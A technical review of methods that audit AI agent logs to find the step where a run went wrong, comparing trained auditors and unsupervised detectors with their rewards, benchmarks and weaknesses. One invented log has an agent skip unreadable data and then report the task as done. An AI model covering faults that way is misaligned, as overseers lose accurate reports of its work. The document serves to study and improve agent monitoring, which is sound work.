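RCTA scored 10 to 20.5 points higher than a single reading of the whole log. DeepSeek V4 Flash with RCTA did better than GPT-5.6 Sol without it, so on these logs the method mattered more than the choice between those two models. But structuring the search doesn't always help, as FALAT lowered the scores of two of the five models. With RCTA, Qwen3.5-35B, the smallest model, still scored far below the others.

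RCTA found the faulty step in 24.1% of all 1,140 runs and ECHO in 13.2%, both using DeepSeek V4 Flash. RCTA's advantage was largest on software repair, where it scored 38.3% and ECHO 7.8%. Those logs record the instructions passed between agents, which suits RCTA particularly well. On VitaBench, RCTA scored 25.0% and ECHO 22.2%.

RCTA's designers also created the benchmark, and the method follows the benchmark's rule that when an instruction is bad, the fault is the instruction rather than the step that carries it out. Some of RCTA's advantage may therefore not transfer to other data. On Who&When, it scored 41.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, only 5.4 points more than the best of the other five methods.

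RCTA also makes more model calls than a single reading, and the researchers did not compare the methods at equal cost. They removed RCTA's components one at a time to see which produced the gain. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 6 points each time, but none of the drops was statistically significant.

RCTA closed less than a fifth of the gap between DeepSeek V4 Flash's score and 100% on the full benchmark. If the ceiling is instead the 40.3% rate at which two annotators agreed, which is only a rough guide, RCTA closed about half of the gap for DeepSeek and slightly more than half for GPT-5.6 Sol on the sample.

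Combining methods could help further, because they often succeed on different logs. With each of the four stronger models, at least one of the other methods found the fault in 27 to 40 runs that RCTA missed. A developer would still need a way to tell which answer was right. In 56 of the 200 runs, none of the six methods found the labelled step with any of those four models.

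## Training a small model to audit logs

Training changes the model itself, whereas structured prompts change only what it reads and in what order. A developer takes an existing small model, called the backbone, gives it logs whose faults are already labelled, and adjusts its parameters until its answers match the labels. The hard part is getting enough labelled logs, since an expert needs about half an hour to find the fault in one.

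Researchers have got around this in three ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained *AgenTracer* on faults that a program found or planted, then checked by rerunning the agents. Liu and colleagues trained TrajAD on tens of thousands of successful logs in which they had planted errors. The TRAVERSE researchers trained their auditor, Scout, on real runs with human-verified labels for every step.

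| | AgenTracer-8B | TrajAD | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
| Faults | natural and injected | injected | natural |
| Logs used for training | about 2,200 | about 57,000 | 1,904 |
| Answer | one agent and one step | a verdict, the first faulty step and a description | a verdict on every step |
| Can answer "no fault" | no | yes | yes |
| Training | reinforcement learning | fine-tuning | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |

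### AgenTracer: labels from rerunning the agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 4,655 logs from six multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general research tasks. They obtained labels for 2,476 of the logs through two procedures.

The first, counterfactual replay, labels failed runs. A large model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the log, the error messages and the correct answer to the task. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction that doesn't reveal the solution. The program inserts the correction into the run and lets the agents continue from there. If they still fail, DeepSeek-R1 tries correcting the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error. Who&When defines a decisive error the same way, but relies on an annotator's judgement instead of a rerun.

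The second procedure plants faults in successful runs. The program changes one action, for example by making a function return nothing, and lets the agents continue. If the run fails, the changed step is labelled as the faulty one. If the agents recover, the program tries another step, so the injected half of the data contains only faults that the agents didn't repair.

As with DoVer, one successful rerun is weak evidence that the corrected step was at fault. Lucky successes matter even more here because the procedure stops at the first success. In the invented log, a rerun could well succeed by luck after a harmless change to step 1, and the procedure would label step 1 as the faulty step without reaching the misread dates at step 3.

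The published prompt has DeepSeek-R1 name the step with the critical error rather than correct each step in turn, so the procedure may work differently in practice. That would avoid many of the false labels at the start of a run, but the labels would then depend partly on DeepSeek-R1's guess about where the fault is.

### AgenTracer: a reward for coming close

The auditor reads the whole log of a failed run, writes out its reasoning, and names one agent and one step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. For each log, the model writes eight answers and a rule scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

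The rule gives half of the reward for the agent and half for the step:

R = F × (0.5a + 0.5s), with s = exp(−d² / 2)

Here F is 1 if the answer follows the required format and 0 otherwise, a is 1 if the answer names the right agent and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance in steps between the answer and the label. These are the rewards for five answers on the invented log, where a planning agent takes steps 1 to 4, a coding agent takes the rest, and the label is step 3.

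| Answer | Distance | Step reward s | Agent reward a | Total R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent, step 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Planning agent, step 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Planning agent, step 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Coding agent, step 5 | 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Coding agent, step 7 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.00 |

The partial credit matters most early in training. If the untrained model finds the right step 4% of the time, all eight of its answers will miss it on about 72% of logs. On those logs, a reward for exact answers alone would be zero for all eight answers, and the model would learn nothing. But partial credit also lets a model get half of the reward by learning which agent usually fails.

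### AgenTracer: reported results

The table shows step accuracy when the auditor is not given the correct answer to the task. The last three rows cover held-out logs from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' own collection.

| Test logs | Qwen3-8B, untrained | AgenTracer-8B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 5.6% | 37.3% | 38.8% | 25.9% |
| Who&When, long | 3.4% | 20.7% | 19.0% | 6.9% |
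| Programming | 1.2% | 18.9% | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 13.0% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 27.4% |
| General tasks | 15.3% | 35.6% | 29.8% | 17.0% |

Training raised the number of faulty steps the backbone found in the short Who&When logs from 7 to 47 out of 126, or from about 6% to 37%. Some of that gain probably came from learning how to answer at all, because the untrained model did worse than random guessing, which finds at least 12% of the faults in these logs.

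According to the abstract, the small model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18% on Who&When, but the largest gap in the results table is 17.4 points, over Gemini at naming the responsible agent. The small model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 at finding the faulty step is at most 3.4 points, and Claude was slightly ahead on short logs when the correct answer was not provided.

AgenTracer-8B didn't always do better on the types of log it had more training data for. It did worst on programming logs, which make up about half of the labelled collection, and best on mathematics logs, of which there are half as many.

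In an example from the paper, a system of agents had to name the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024, and it gave the wrong one. The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the error to a programming mistake at step 6. AgenTracer-8B traced the error to step 2, where an agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date, although the evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

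Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the audits help agents do better. After each failed attempt, they gave the agents the auditor's reasoning to use in the next one, repeating this for three rounds. Success rates rose by between 4.8% and 14.2% across three systems and three sets of tasks, with the largest gain on mathematics problems. Two older methods, in which GPT-4.1 criticised the agents' work, did worse. One of them, CRITIC, lowered one system's score on research questions by 5.5% after three rounds.

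These gains suggest that the feedback is useful, but they don't show that it helped by locating the fault. The comparison doesn't include a second attempt without feedback or one with feedback from the untrained Qwen3-8B. Either would show how much of the improvement came from the training.

### TrajAD: planting errors in good logs

Liu and colleagues started with AgentBank, a public collection of successful agent runs. It covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, using websites, and acting in simulated physical environments (embodied AI). They had a language model check 37,625 runs for sound reasoning and kept 34,436.

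They then made a faulty copy of each run with a procedure they call perturb-and-complete. Suppose the agent in the invented log had read the dates correctly and saved the right totals. The procedure would turn this sound log into a faulty one as follows:

1. **Perturb.** The program picks a step, preferably one in the middle of the log, and changes it. At step 3, for instance, the thought could now state that the month comes first.
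2. **Complete.** A language model writes the rest of the log so that it follows from the change. The agent writes its script with the wrong date format and carries on down the wrong path.
3. **Label.** The program records step 3 as the first faulty step. Nobody has to read the log, because the position of the error is already known.

The planted errors fall into three types, in roughly equal numbers. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or takes a wrong action. In a process inefficiency, it wastes steps on a loop or a detour but gets the same result. In an unwarranted continuation, it keeps going when it should stop. To create this last type, the program might remove a tool that the task requires, or add a message that the task is complete and have the agent ignore it.

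The procedure successfully planted an error in 31,742 runs. These faulty logs and their error-free originals form TrajBench, a dataset of 63,484 logs from 13 tasks. People checked 500 of the logs and agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled step in 94.5%. This check shows that the planted error is usually at the labelled step, but not that it resembles the errors agents make on their own.

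### TrajAD: training with adapters

TrajAD is trained by fine-tuning alone. It learns to produce the correct report for each log. The report gives a verdict and, if there is a fault, the first faulty step and a description of the error.

Liu and colleagues did not adjust all of the model's parameters. They used low-rank adapters, which leave the original parameters as they are and add a small correction to them. If W₀ is a table of numbers (a matrix) in the original model, the trained model uses

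W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are two much narrower matrices, and training changes only these two. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, W₀ has a million numbers. With adapters of rank 8, the size used for TrajAD, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so training has to set only 16,000 numbers. According to the paper, the adapters affect 1.8% of the model's parameters. The training ran on a single graphics processor, which puts this recipe within reach of a small company or a university group.

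### TrajAD: joint exact match and results

TrajAD's main score for locating faults is joint exact match, which requires both the right step and a description that resembles the reference text. The measure of resemblance is

similarity = 2M / L

where M is the number of characters in matching stretches of the two texts and L is their combined length. "Date" and "data" share the stretch "dat", so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75, far above the threshold of 0.2. The measure compares spelling, not meaning, so a correct description in different words can score lower than a wrong one in similar words.

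In early tests without the text condition, models scored about 71.5%, which Liu and colleagues attributed largely to guessing. That is surprisingly high for guessing, so the position of the planted errors may have been easy to predict.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Joint exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, untrained | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
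| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 68.6% | 64.7% | 9.1% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.75% |

The very large difference in joint exact match probably overstates how much better TrajAD is at finding the step. TrajAD was trained on tens of thousands of reference descriptions and learned how they are worded, while the untrained models described the error in their own words. The paper doesn't report step accuracy alone for the same models, which would separate skill at finding the step from familiarity with the wording. It also doesn't test any frontier model.

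To see whether the skill carries over to new tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a version without any embodied AI logs and then tested it on them. It scored 38.25%, compared with 11.48% for the untrained model and 52.54% for a version trained on all five areas, so about two thirds of the improvement carried over. Detection carried over almost completely, with an F1 of 83.1% without training in that area and 83.8% with it. However, only the tasks in the test logs were new, because the errors came from the same procedure and were of the same three types as in training.

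Scores improved as the training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 logs, where joint exact match reached 61.02%. With the full set of about 60,000, joint exact match fell to 53.75%. The researchers attribute the drop to the added logs interfering with what the model had already learned, but they don't test this explanation. The test set has around 3,000 faulty logs, so the drop is too large to be due to chance in which logs were chosen for testing. It could still reflect variation between training runs, since the paper reports only one result for each training set size.

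A larger backbone didn't help either. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on the full dataset had an F1 of 79.0%, slightly below the 81.8% of the 4-billion-parameter version.

### Scout: natural errors with borrowed explanations

Scout's 2,416 labelled logs come from real runs in software engineering and terminal work, and 1,088 of them contain at least one wrong step. The logs average about 31 steps, and 9% of all steps are wrong. Scout's developers used 1,904 of the logs for training and kept the science runs out entirely.

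The labels mark each step as correct or incorrect but include no explanation. To teach Scout to reason about the steps, the developers gave each log and its labels to a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and had it write an analysis that judged every step. They kept an analysis only if all of its verdicts matched the labels, and otherwise had the model try again.

Gemini 3 Flash did poorly as a judge on TRAVERSE's software engineering runs. In this recipe, the labels show which steps are wrong, and the larger model only has to explain why. But the check covers only the verdicts, so a model told that step 3 is wrong can give a plausible but mistaken reason, and Scout would learn from that too. The larger model is also given the labels when it writes its explanations, while Scout has to judge the steps without them.

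Training had two stages. In the first, Scout learned to reproduce the analyses in three passes through the data. In the second, it generated four analyses of its own for each of the same logs, and GRPO made the better ones more likely.

### Scout: why the reward multiplies two recalls

The second stage needs a rule for scoring an analysis that judges every step. The simplest rule gives a reward only if every verdict is right, but this leaves the model very little to learn from on long runs. If a model judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every step right in 21% of attempts on a 30-step run and 0.6% of attempts on a 100-step run.

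Another option is to average two recalls. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the model marks as correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it marks as incorrect. A model that marks every step as correct has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, so its average is

(1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

without finding a single mistake. A model that flags steps at random does just as well. If it flags a share f of all steps, then R_c = 1 − f and R_i = f, and the average is always 0.5. Real skill adds little at first. A model that catches 20% of the wrong steps and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones has an average of (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, barely more than a model that does nothing.

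The product of the two recalls doesn't have this problem. It is zero for a model that marks everything as correct (1 × 0) or everything as incorrect (0 × 1), and 0.18 for the slightly skilled model (0.9 × 0.2).

But the product has a weakness of its own. If none of the four analyses of a log catches a real mistake, they all score zero and the model can't learn which was better. Scout's developers therefore added a smaller reward for a correct verdict on the whole run:

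r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V

V is 1 if the model is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 if it is wrong. On a run with mistakes, R_step is R_c × R_i. On a run without mistakes, R_i doesn't exist, so R_step is 1 if the model marks every step as correct and 0 if it flags any.

The table covers eight possible analyses of a 30-step run in which three steps are wrong. It compares the average of the recalls with their product and the full reward.

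| Steps marked as wrong | R_c | R_i | Average | Product | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 sound step | 0.96 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 of the 3 wrong steps | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 2 of the 3 wrong steps | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| All 3 wrong steps and 9 sound ones | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
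| All 3 wrong steps and 1 sound one | 0.96 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Exactly the 3 wrong steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, the reward in the fifth row is 0.7 × (1 × 0.67) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.77. If Scout's four analyses were those in the first, third, fourth and fifth rows, their average reward would be 0.40. Training would make the two analyses that found a real mistake more likely and the other two less likely.

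The reward still favours caution. Marking every step as correct earns nothing on a faulty run but 1.0 on a sound one. Since 55% of the 2,416 logs are sound, a model that never flagged anything would earn 0.55 on average. Suppose Scout estimates that a run has a mistake with probability q, and that it would find one of the three wrong steps. Flagging that step earns 0.53q on average, while reporting no mistakes earns 1 − q, so flagging has the higher expected reward only if q is above about 65%. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so this is a rough guide. This should help counter the over-flagging common among frontier judges, but also cause Scout to miss some mistakes.

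The reward also doesn't give extra weight to the first mistake, which is what TRAVERSE tests. Scout's answer in that test is the first step it marks as wrong. An analysis that finds all three wrong steps but also flags a sound step before them gets a reward of 0.97 but gives the wrong answer in the test. Missing the first of the three wrong steps lowers the reward no more than missing the last. A developer who only needs the first mistake could add a reward term for it, perhaps with partial credit for near misses as in AgenTracer.

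### Scout: the missing locating scores

Two tests measure how well Scout locates mistakes. One uses 258 held-out runs (207 of terminal work and 51 of software engineering), of which 133 failed. The other uses the science runs. According to the abstract, Scout does far better than the six frontier judges, and its skill transfers to areas outside its training data.

However, the results section and tables do not give Scout's step accuracy on either set. They report scores for Scout only on a different task, choosing the best of several attempts by an agent. The published results therefore don't yet support the claim about locating mistakes.

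When the scores appear, they will have wide margins of error. For a step accuracy of 40%, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points either way with 133 failed runs, and about 16 points with the 38 failed science runs.

The scores should also come from the held-out runs rather than from all of TRAVERSE. The 2,416 labelled logs and the 102 science runs add up to the study's total of 2,518 runs, so the training logs and the benchmark evidently come from the same collection. If so, at least 800 of the 1,321 software engineering and terminal runs in TRAVERSE were also in Scout's training data.

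### Natural or injected errors

Anyone training an auditor for their own agents first has to decide where the errors should come from. Injected errors are easy to produce and their positions are known, but a model can learn to recognise signs of the injection instead of the error itself. In a faulty TrajBench log, the steps before the planted error come from one source and the steps after it come from a language model. An auditor could locate the error from the change in writing style without understanding what went wrong. To remove this clue, the same language model could also rewrite the second half of the sound logs without adding an error.

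The sound originals may provide another clue. Liu and colleagues set aside 10% of the samples from each task for testing. If they drew these samples without keeping pairs together, about 90% of the faulty test logs have their sound original in the training data. The two logs match until the planted error, so a model that remembered the original could find the error by noticing where the copy differs. Keeping both logs of a pair in the same set, either training or test, prevents this.

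Injected errors can also occur at different points in a log from real ones. Liu and colleagues preferred to inject errors at steps in the middle of the log, but in TRAVERSE's failed terminal runs, which have a median length of 24 steps, the median first mistake is at step 7. A model trained on errors in the middle could learn to place the first mistake too late.

Natural errors avoid these problems but take far more work to label. Deshpande and colleagues released just 148 annotated logs. AgenTracer combines both kinds of error, and its results on Who&When show that this mixture can improve a model's accuracy on natural failures, though Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't report how much each kind contributed. A reasonable plan is to use injected errors for most of the training data and save hand-labelled natural failures for testing, preferably from the agents the auditor will check.

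### How many labels

AgenTracer improved a lot with about 2,200 labelled logs, while TrajAD was still improving at 50,000. The difference in log counts is smaller than it looks because the labels contain different amounts of information. TrajAD and AgenTracer label one faulty step per log, while Scout labels every step, which gives it roughly 59,000 labels from 1,904 logs.

At the pace of the experts who labelled Who&When, labelling 1,904 logs by hand would take about 870 hours, and those experts marked only one step per log. Rerunning logs to get labels saves this time but requires a lot of computation. If the fault is at step 12, counterfactual replay has to correct and rerun the log 12 times to find it, and more if it repeats each rerun to rule out lucky successes.

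Before paying for more labels, a developer can train the model on a quarter, half and all of the existing labels and compare the scores on natural failures. If the score has stopped rising, more labels of the same kind probably won't help much.

### Which backbone

All three auditors use a Qwen3 model with four or eight billion parameters. TrajAD's results suggest that the larger size isn't worth the extra compute, but this is one comparison on injected errors, and the paper reports only a detection score for the larger model. None of the three studies trained a much larger model on the same labels, so the results show that training helps small models but don't show that they suit the job better than large ones.

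Scout's backbone could already reason at length before answering, which suits a task that requires judging each step. Scout's developers also trained a Gemma model the same way to show that the training method doesn't depend on Qwen, but they don't report separate scores for it.

### What context length

An auditor's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits which logs it can read. Scout's fine-tuning allowed for 128,000 tokens, enough for most runs of 30 steps and many much longer ones. The bug-fixing logs in TRAIL average about 617,000 tokens, nearly five times as much. For these, a developer would have to shorten the observations or split the log. Either can remove the evidence that a step is wrong, such as the line in the README that contradicts the agent's note about the dates.

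The length of the answer also matters if the auditor has to judge every step. During reinforcement learning, Scout's analyses could be at most about 8,000 tokens long. That leaves around 260 tokens per step for a run of 31 steps, but only 40 for a run of 200, which is a sentence or two. An auditor that names a single step, like AgenTracer-8B, can devote its whole answer to the few steps that look suspicious.

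## Detectors that need no labelled errors

The auditors in the previous section learned from logs whose faulty steps were labelled. Such labels are scarce because they take a lot of work to produce and experts often disagree about them.

Some detectors learn from material that is much easier to collect than labelled errors. Successful runs show what normal work looks like. Failed runs contain errors, even if nobody knows at which step. Comparing copies of a language model from before and after its last stage of training shows which actions the training encouraged.

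### How successful runs usually unfold

Yeh and colleagues trained OAT (One-class Agent Tracing) only on successful runs. They had 103 of them, from an agent working on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require outside tools such as databases. They used about 80 for training and the rest to set a threshold. OAT scores a log as follows:

1. A language model reads the log. OAT averages the model's hidden states over each step and compresses the result to 64 numbers, hₜ.
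2. OAT draws a smooth curve X through these points, so that the run becomes a path.
3. A three-layer network, f, tries to reproduce the path. It starts from the task instruction and updates an internal state z according to how the curve moves.
4. At each step, OAT compares the reproduced point, ĥₜ, with the actual one.

The update and the score are

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) dX(v)

eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

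where u runs from 0 at the instruction to 1 at the last step. If each step had only two numbers, an actual point of (1.0, 0.5) and a reproduced one of (0.7, 0.1) would give a score of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Training makes these scores small on successful runs, so a high score means that the run has moved in an unfamiliar way. Because u depends on the run's total length, OAT in this form needs the finished log.

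OAT then flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step above a threshold. Yeh and colleagues set the threshold so that 20% of the steps in held-out successful runs exceed it.

### A threshold on the invented log

Suppose that threshold is 2.0, and the invented log gets these made-up scores.

| Step | What the agent does | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | 0.6 | no |
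| 2 | Opens the README | 0.8 | no |
| 3 | Notes the wrong date format | 1.2 | no |
| 4 | Checks that pandas is installed | 2.3 | yes |
| 5 | Writes the script | 1.0 | no |
| 6 | Counts the empty cells | 1.5 | no |
| 7 | Runs the script and gets an error | 3.4 | yes |
| 8 | Makes the script skip unreadable dates | 2.7 | yes |
| 9 | Runs the script again | 0.9 | no |
| 10 | Reports the task as done | 0.7 | no |

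Step 4 is correct and gets a high score only because few of the successful runs included such a check. Step 7 is the symptom, and step 8 is a real error. The detector misses the first mistake, at step 3, because it looks like an ordinary note. Lowering the threshold to 1.1 would catch step 3 but would flag half the log, including the harmless steps 4 and 6.

The threshold also makes false alarms common. If each step of a sound run has a 20% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a seven-step run gets at least one flag 79% of the time. OAT is therefore a tool for searching runs already known to have failed, and Yeh and colleagues tested it only on such runs.

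### What OAT gained

For the main test, Yeh and colleagues marked every step that contributed to the failure in 88 failed MCP-Atlas runs, an average of 1.6 steps per run. They also tested OAT on Who&When, whose tasks and agents were not in its training data. F1 and AUROC apply here to the steps within each log, not to whole runs.

| Method | F1, MCP-Atlas | AUROC, MCP-Atlas | F1, Who&When | AUROC, Who&When |
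|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random step | 25.5% | 0.53 | 13.7% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 0.51 | 15.1% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 0.52 | 15.2% | 0.58 |
| Isolation forest | 41.1% | 0.59 | not tested | not tested |
| OAT, three highest steps | 42.0% | 0.63 | 22.5% | 0.76 |
| OAT, threshold | 43.5% | 0.63 | 21.1% | 0.76 |

On MCP-Atlas, OAT's F1 was more than 20 points higher than either GPT model's. But an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector from 2008 that scores each step separately, came within 2.4 points of OAT. Most of the gain therefore doesn't come from modelling how a run unfolds.

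Some of it comes from flagging more steps, since the random method in the table flags only one. In a seven-step log with one faulty step, flagging one step at random gives an average F1 of 14%, and flagging three at random gives 21%.

The GPT models' scores are also suspiciously low, since both did worse on MCP-Atlas than a single random guess. The published prompt requires step numbers, but its log template doesn't number the steps, so the models had to count them. Miscounting could have made many of their answers wrong.

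Yeh and colleagues report that OAT is 200 to 5,000 times faster than the GPT models. It took 7 milliseconds per MCP-Atlas log, compared with about 4 seconds for GPT-4o and 40 seconds for GPT-5. The 7 milliseconds excludes computing the hidden states, which the agent's own model has already produced while working. A developer whose agent runs on a commercial model usually can't get those states and has to run a second model over the log. That takes about a second on two high-end graphics processors, so OAT is then 4 to 35 times faster.

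### Learning from failed runs

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* introduced SOAP, which learns from runs known to have failed but without step labels. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, so the combined steps of many failed runs mainly show what ordinary steps look like.

SOAP collects the hidden states of all these steps and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they extend. It keeps a band of these directions and measures how far each step of a new log extends along them. If q is the average squared extent, the base score is

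S = 1 / (q + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A step that extends little in the usual directions gets a high score.

The second part of SOAP deals with symptoms, which often score higher than the mistake that caused them. It uses the model's attention to estimate how much each later step draws on each earlier one, then passes part of the later scores back:

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

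Here Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps that draw on step i, weighted by how strongly each draws on it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that, in the made-up example above, steps 7 and 8 both draw on the script from step 5, and γ is 1. The same correction then raises step 5's score from 1.0 to 1.0 + (3.4 + 2.7)/2 = 4.05. Step 7 stays at 3.4 if no later step draws on it, so the blame moves from the symptom to the faulty script. The blame doesn't reach step 3, whose score rises only to 2.2 because the correction adds step 5's original score of 1.0, not its corrected score.

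With the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short Who&When logs and 34.5% of the long ones. Without the correction that passes scores back, the figures were 39.2% and 33.3%, so the correction helped mainly on the short logs. The labelled step was among SOAP's three highest-scoring steps in 74.6% of the short logs, compared with about 36% for three steps chosen at random.

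### What the failures add

To test what SOAP learns from failures, its developers replaced the runs that supply the directions. The table shows step accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B.

| Source of the directions | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| Successful MCP-Atlas runs | 38.1% | 28.7% |
| Failed MCP-Atlas runs | 42.9% | 28.7% |
| Failed Who&When runs | 47.6% | 34.5% |

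Replacing successful MCP-Atlas runs with failed ones raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the short logs, or about 3 of the 63 logs in each test, and made no difference on the long ones. With a second model, the gains were 4.2 points on the short logs and 2.3 on the long ones. Failed runs therefore seem to help a little, but the differences are about as large as the variation between random splits of the data. Using runs from the same benchmark helped at least as much with Qwen3.5-9B.

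Random directions contain no information about agents, yet on short logs their accuracy was surprisingly high, almost three times the 12% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that SOAP uses some step labels to choose its settings, although it learns its directions without them. Its developers set aside a fifth of the logs, about 25 of the short ones, and used the labels on those logs to choose the layer, the band of directions, γ and two other settings. With 20 directions, they had 210 possible bands to choose from for each layer. SOAP's published accuracy therefore depends on having some labelled logs.

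SOAP still made better use of the labels than a linear classifier trained directly on the same logs. The classifier scored 43.9% on the short test logs and 20.7% on the long ones, less than SOAP on both.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A correct step can be unusual just because it contains rare text, such as a long file name. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, reduce this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the step before and after reinforcement learning. Rare text is improbable under both versions of the model, so its effect largely cancels out.

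The score, called the progress advantage, is

A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

where s is the log so far, a is the next token, π is the probability after training, π_ref is the probability before it, and β is a positive constant. If training halved a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the score would be −0.69β. Doubling it would give +0.69β. Combining the token scores, for instance by averaging them, gives a score for the step, and the step with the lowest score is the suspected error.

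The formula follows from a common training objective, in which the model earns rewards but pays a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from its earlier version. The best possible model under this objective has

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / β)

where A is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the average action in the same situation. Taking logarithms gives the score.

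The proof assumes that training reached this optimum and that π_ref is the model training started from. Outsiders can rarely check either assumption, because developers seldom release intermediate versions. Oh and colleagues therefore usually compare the final model with its public base model.

To measure how much this substitute weakens the score, they trained a small model themselves on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For each of 64 puzzles, they used the score to choose one of 128 attempts. The chosen attempt always succeeded when the score used the true starting model. With the public base model, the chosen attempts succeeded only 4.1 percentage points more often than random picks.

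On the long Who&When logs, Oh and colleagues report accuracy close to that of AgenTracer-8B, which was trained on labelled steps. They also used the score to predict whether whole runs would succeed, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87 for four models on simulated airline customer service. They chose the best way of combining the token scores for each application, so this method also benefits from some known outcomes.

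### Checking a whole plan

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small network on 5,752 sound plans, each paired with its task. The network reads the steps in order and compresses them to 128 numbers, then tries to rebuild the steps from those numbers. A separate part turns the task into 128 numbers as well. Training minimises a combination of two losses:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

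The contrastive loss trains the network to place each task closer to its own plan than to the plans for other tasks. This loss is zero once the wrong plan is at least 1 unit further away than the right one. If the right plan is 0.5 away and the wrong one 1.2, the loss is 0.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.3. The reconstruction loss measures how badly the network rebuilds the steps, so it should be high for a badly ordered plan. F1 on a validation set was 0.92 with both losses, 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone and 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone.

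For the main test, GPT-5 added one to three wrong steps to sound plans. In one example, a plan for changing a customer's phone contract gained a step to search for new apps. Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 on one collection of plans and 0.94 on the other, and a check took 32 milliseconds. Length could explain some of this accuracy, because the added steps make a faulty plan longer than the original.

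Trajectory Guard gives one verdict for the whole plan, so it detects faults but doesn't locate them. Its error in reconstructing each step might indicate where the fault is, but Advani does not test this. Its F1 score also falls from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, because the network has to compress every plan into 128 numbers, however long the plan is.

### When mistakes look normal

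The invented log showed that an unusual step can be correct. A mistake can also be so common that it doesn't look unusual. If an agent often misreads dates but most of its tasks don't depend on them, many of its successful runs will contain the mistake, and OAT will learn it as normal. This is a realistic concern, given how many solved runs in TRAVERSE contain mistakes.

Learning from failures doesn't remove the problem, because a mistake that occurs in most of the failed runs helps to define SOAP's usual directions and may get a low score. The progress advantage has a similar weakness, because it gives a positive score to a bad habit that training happened to reward. All three methods are therefore likely to miss an agent's most frequent errors.

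Some early mistakes also look normal because the reasoning is plausible. In one MCP-Atlas run, an agent had to find a crime record in a local file but failed to identify the right tool at step 1. OAT gave step 1 a low score and flagged step 11, where the agent reported that it could not open the file. Yeh and colleagues accept that an anomaly is not necessarily a cause.

### Unfamiliar tasks

A new kind of task can make every step look unusual, even the correct ones. OAT has a gate that weakens unfamiliar movements in a run, which raised its AUROC on Who&When by 0.17. It also adjusts the hidden states to match their overall statistics to those of the training runs. In the main test, Yeh and colleagues calculated this adjustment from all the Who&When logs, including the one OAT was scoring. When they calculated it only from other logs, OAT's scores fell on every measure, to roughly the level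 of GPT-5.

Even with the full adjustment, OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the step labelled as faulty in only 45% of logs, compared with about 30% for three random steps. SOAP's developers also ran OAT on Who&When with Qwen3.5-9B, counting only its highest-scoring step. OAT was right in 16.7% of the short logs and 10.1% of the long ones. Naming the longest step did better, at 19.1% and 19.5%.

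Trajectory Guard flagged 92% of the failed runs in Who&When, but that test contained no sound runs. It might have flagged sound runs just as often, since these logs look very different from the plans it was trained on. There is better evidence for using the progress advantage on logs from other models. Oh and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict the success of two other models' airline runs, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73, but this test didn't involve locating errors.

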